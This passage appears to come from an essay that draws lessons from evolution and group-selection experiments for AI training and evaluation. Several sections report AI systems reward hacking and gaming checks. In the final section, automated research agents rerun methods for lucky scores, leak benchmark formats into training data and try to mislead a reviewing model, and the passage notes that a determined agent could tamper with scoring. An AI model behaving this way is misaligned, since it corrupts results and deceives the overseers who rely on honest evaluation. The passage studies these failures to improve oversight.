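Without a baseline, researchers may also wrongly blame evolution for a failure. If independent samples from the same model do just as badly with the same amount of compute, the problem is probably the model, the task or the scorer, and changing how parents are chosen is unlikely to fix it.

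Evolution's margins over independent sampling in these results are probably too low for longer searches. The comparison stopped when the independent samples ran out. By then, sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, but evolution was still getting better. The margins also depend on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average ratio at equal cost was 1.30 on the three tasks about computer systems, and between 1.53 and 1.59 for data transfers. Repeatedly editing a good program seems to work well on the Heilbronn problem, but a researcher can't assume that it will on a new task.

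### Flour beetles selected for small populations

In the 1960s, some biologists believed that predators limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Critics replied that an animal that breeds freely has more offspring than its restrained neighbours and also benefits from the food they leave. Restraint could still spread by *group selection* if groups of restrained breeders survived or founded new groups often enough to outweigh the disadvantage within each group. The mathematics suggested that this would rarely happen.

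In the 1970s, the biologist Michael Wade applied group selection to flour beetles in the laboratory. He kept many small populations and bred each new set from the largest populations in one treatment and from the smallest in another. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20.

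Wade also kept control populations without selection between groups, and these shrank from over 200 adults to about 50. Without these controls, he could have wrongly concluded that selection for large groups had failed, since 178 is less than the starting size, even though it had prevented most of the decline. He could also have credited selection for small groups with the whole fall to 20, although most of that fall also occurred in the controls.

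The beetle groups that Wade selected for small size stayed small partly through cannibalism, though someone who expected restraint might have predicted that the beetles would simply lay fewer eggs. *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* (Baer, Travis and Higgins, 2000) cites later work linking the evolution of population size in these beetles to larvae that eat eggs, a behaviour with a genetic basis. Wade also found changes in fertility and development time, so it is too simple to say, as popular accounts sometimes do, that the beetles became cannibals instead of restraining themselves. He had selected for a low number of adults, and any inherited trait that lowered the number could spread. Similarly, a researcher who selects groups of AI agents for few reported conflicts could end up with agents that don't report them.

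The experiment showed that group selection can work, even against selection within groups, but not how much it matters in nature. According to a University of Utah lecture, most biologists doubt that it matters much, because groups usually differ less than individuals do and often last for many generations. The effect in flour beetles was stronger than the models predicted, according to the same lecture.

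David Sloan Wilson, a biologist who has long defended group selection, offers an explanation in Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*. He argues that the models assumed genes act simply and separately, but interactions between animals can turn small genetic differences between groups into large differences in outcomes. He also thinks that laboratory groups form much as natural ones do. That is open to question, since the experimenters bred from the smallest half of the groups, and nobody makes that selection in nature.

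### A careful experiment that found nothing

Baer and colleagues tried the same kind of selection on a small fish. They kept eight lines of four tanks each. Every six weeks they bred from the two tanks with the most fish in half the lines and from the two with the fewest in the other half. After six rounds, the lines selected for large populations averaged about 160 fish and the others about 143, a difference that chance could easily have produced.

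This failure is more useful than most. The four lines in each direction showed how much lines varied for reasons unrelated to selection. The researchers also simulated the experiment a thousand times for each of several assumed strengths of inheritance, to find out how large an inherited effect it could have missed. Without such a check, "we found no effect" may mean only that the experiment was too small to find one.

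Even so, the result counts mainly against one way of doing group selection. After each round, the researchers mixed the fish from the two surviving tanks and divided them among four new tanks. They knew that founding each new tank from a single old one should give a stronger response, but they mixed the fish to avoid inbreeding. They suggest that this form of group selection may work only with very small populations or little migration, which another experiment would have to test.

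Changing the implementation can reverse a result. Prosocial World describes William Muir's attempts to breed hens that lay more eggs in shared cages. When he bred from the best layer in each cage, production fell, because those hens had succeeded partly by attacking the others. Production rose by 160 per cent in six generations when he instead bred from all the hens in the best cages. Someone who had tried only the first method might have concluded that breeding could not raise egg production in cages.

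### Similar exploits from different training methods

Lessons from evolution are more useful to AI developers if other training methods fail in similar ways. *AI Finds A Way*, which Dharna and colleagues published in August 2026, extends Lehman and colleagues' collection of evolutionary surprises to the rest of machine learning. Of its 26 accounts, 16 are new and the other 10 come from interviews, papers and posts. Several closely resemble evolutionary cases.

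| Weakness | Evolutionary search | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A score that only roughly matches the aim | Sims's creatures fell over instead of walking | A boat in a racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race |
| A judge that can make mistakes | Prompts fooled the safety classifier in Rainbow Teaming | A robot hand moved between the camera and an object, so that human judges thought it was holding the object |
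| Help from outside the task | Layzell's circuits amplified radio signals from nearby computers | Fighters in StarCraft II ran out of bounds, where the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them |

Some matches are even closer. Reinforcement learning has produced behavior similar to Sims's falling towers. Dharna and colleagues also compare the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows with a simulated humanoid that slid on its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground. That pair is weaker evidence than it looks, because the humanoid's training combined reinforcement learning with quality-diversity search, so the two methods were not independent.

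The collection shows that reward hacking is not unique to evolution, since a few clear cases are enough to establish that. It can't support the stronger claim that such behaviour is "the rule and not the exception", because it relied on a call for surprising stories, as Lehman and colleagues' collection did, and nobody counted the exploits that one method found and another missed.

A run that finds no exploit is only weak evidence that none exists, because a better search may find one in the same environment. In one account, researchers rewarded agents in the dungeon game NetHack for reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Their agent earned the reward 40 per cent of the time, which was unprecedented. It had stayed on the first level and eaten a mould that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters change appearance at random until one looked like the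 Oracle. The reward code counted that monster as the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and the researchers think theirs did because it explored better.

Whether a lesson from evolutionary training applies to other methods depends on what caused the failure. Any method that optimises a flawed score hard enough may exploit the flaw. But a failure caused by copying whole candidates, as in Eicher's simulation, need not occur when gradient descent adjusts a single network.

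### Humans as evidence about trained AI

Natural selection favoured the ancestors who left the most copies of their genes, yet people use contraception, and hardly anyone tries to have as many descendants as possible. Alignment researchers disagree about whether this is evidence about AI.

Some people point out that evolution applied the same criterion, leaving descendants, for hundreds of millions of years and still produced minds that want other things, such as food, sex, friendship and status. These went along with leaving descendants until people changed their surroundings. A network trained on a score might likewise learn to pursue whatever went along with a high score in training. Greater intelligence may not correct this, since biologists understand genetic fitness very well and do not adopt it as their goal.

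Others reply that evolution selected genomes rather than training brains directly. Genomes build brains, which then learn for themselves. Evolution doesn't correct the brain of a person who uses contraception, whereas gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in response to what the network has just done. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and the brain perhaps 100 trillion connections, so genes can't specify most of what a person learns and have to work through crude drives. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could turn into a desire, while a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what people want from it. And AI developers can notice unwanted behaviour and retrain the model.

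These differences make the comparison much weaker, but they don't remove the worry, because gradient descent corrects only behaviour that occurs in training. Two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training earn the same score, and the difference between them may appear only after release. Human evolution is good evidence that optimising for one thing can produce a capable mind that wants another, but poor evidence of how often this happens, because it is a single case with no control and nobody can rerun it.

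An experiment could test the central disagreement over whether humans departed from genetic fitness because evolution shaped their goals so indirectly. Researchers could select one group of simulated agents for a high score, evolving inborn rewards that the agents learn from during their lives, and train a second group directly on the same score by gradient descent. They would then introduce a counterpart of contraception, an action that provides what used to precede a high score without raising the score. If both groups chose this action equally often, indirectness would be a poor explanation. If only the first group chose it, we could learn much less from the human case about networks trained by gradient descent.

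### Checks on automated alignment researchers

Some alignment research now resembles an evolutionary search, with many attempts that build on the best so far. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described work from Anthropic's fellows programme in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train away ten faults in small language models, including deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes. An evaluator then measured how much of the possible improvement the attempt had achieved on each of three to five benchmarks:

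closed fraction = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, so a method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. An ordinary average would have given it 60 per cent.

The agents never saw the test questions, and for each fault the researchers hid the existence of another benchmark from them. On all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so it was no longer a strictly held-out test of those methods. They therefore ran an audit in which another AI model invented new scenarios and conversed with the trained model. Models trained with the chosen methods did better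 than the untrained models in almost every case. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, the improvement did not generalise.

Before each attempt, the agent had to write a short paper on its method and the reasons for it. The system froze this paper before any results came in, so the agent could not invent a new rationale afterwards. The frozen paper is close to a prediction, although the agent did not have to state which result would count as a failure.

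Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked the code before training, and after the runs a monitor searched the agents' records for cheating. It found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent), none of them among the methods that the researchers reported. In 26 cases the agent had rerun the same method, hoping for a luckier score, which exploits the way selection favours noise. One of these reruns reached the top three. In other cases, agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. The true rate may be higher, since the agents and the model that reviewed their work may share blind spots. Chen and colleagues also warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

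The comparison with people has a weaker baseline. The best automated method beat the best idea from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed one. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. In a better-controlled test, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction. Both groups had read the same published research, so the test shows only that one more idea at the start made little difference, not that human ideas are useless.

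The study also found no significant loss of general abilities, but its check was too insensitive for this to be reassuring. The researchers rejected any method that significantly harmed a model's general abilities, and all ten reported methods passed. However, the check could detect only drops of about 11 to 13 points or more. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. No single fall was statistically significant, but ten out of ten is hard to attribute to chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged. A larger set of test questions would show how much the safety improvements reduce general abilities.
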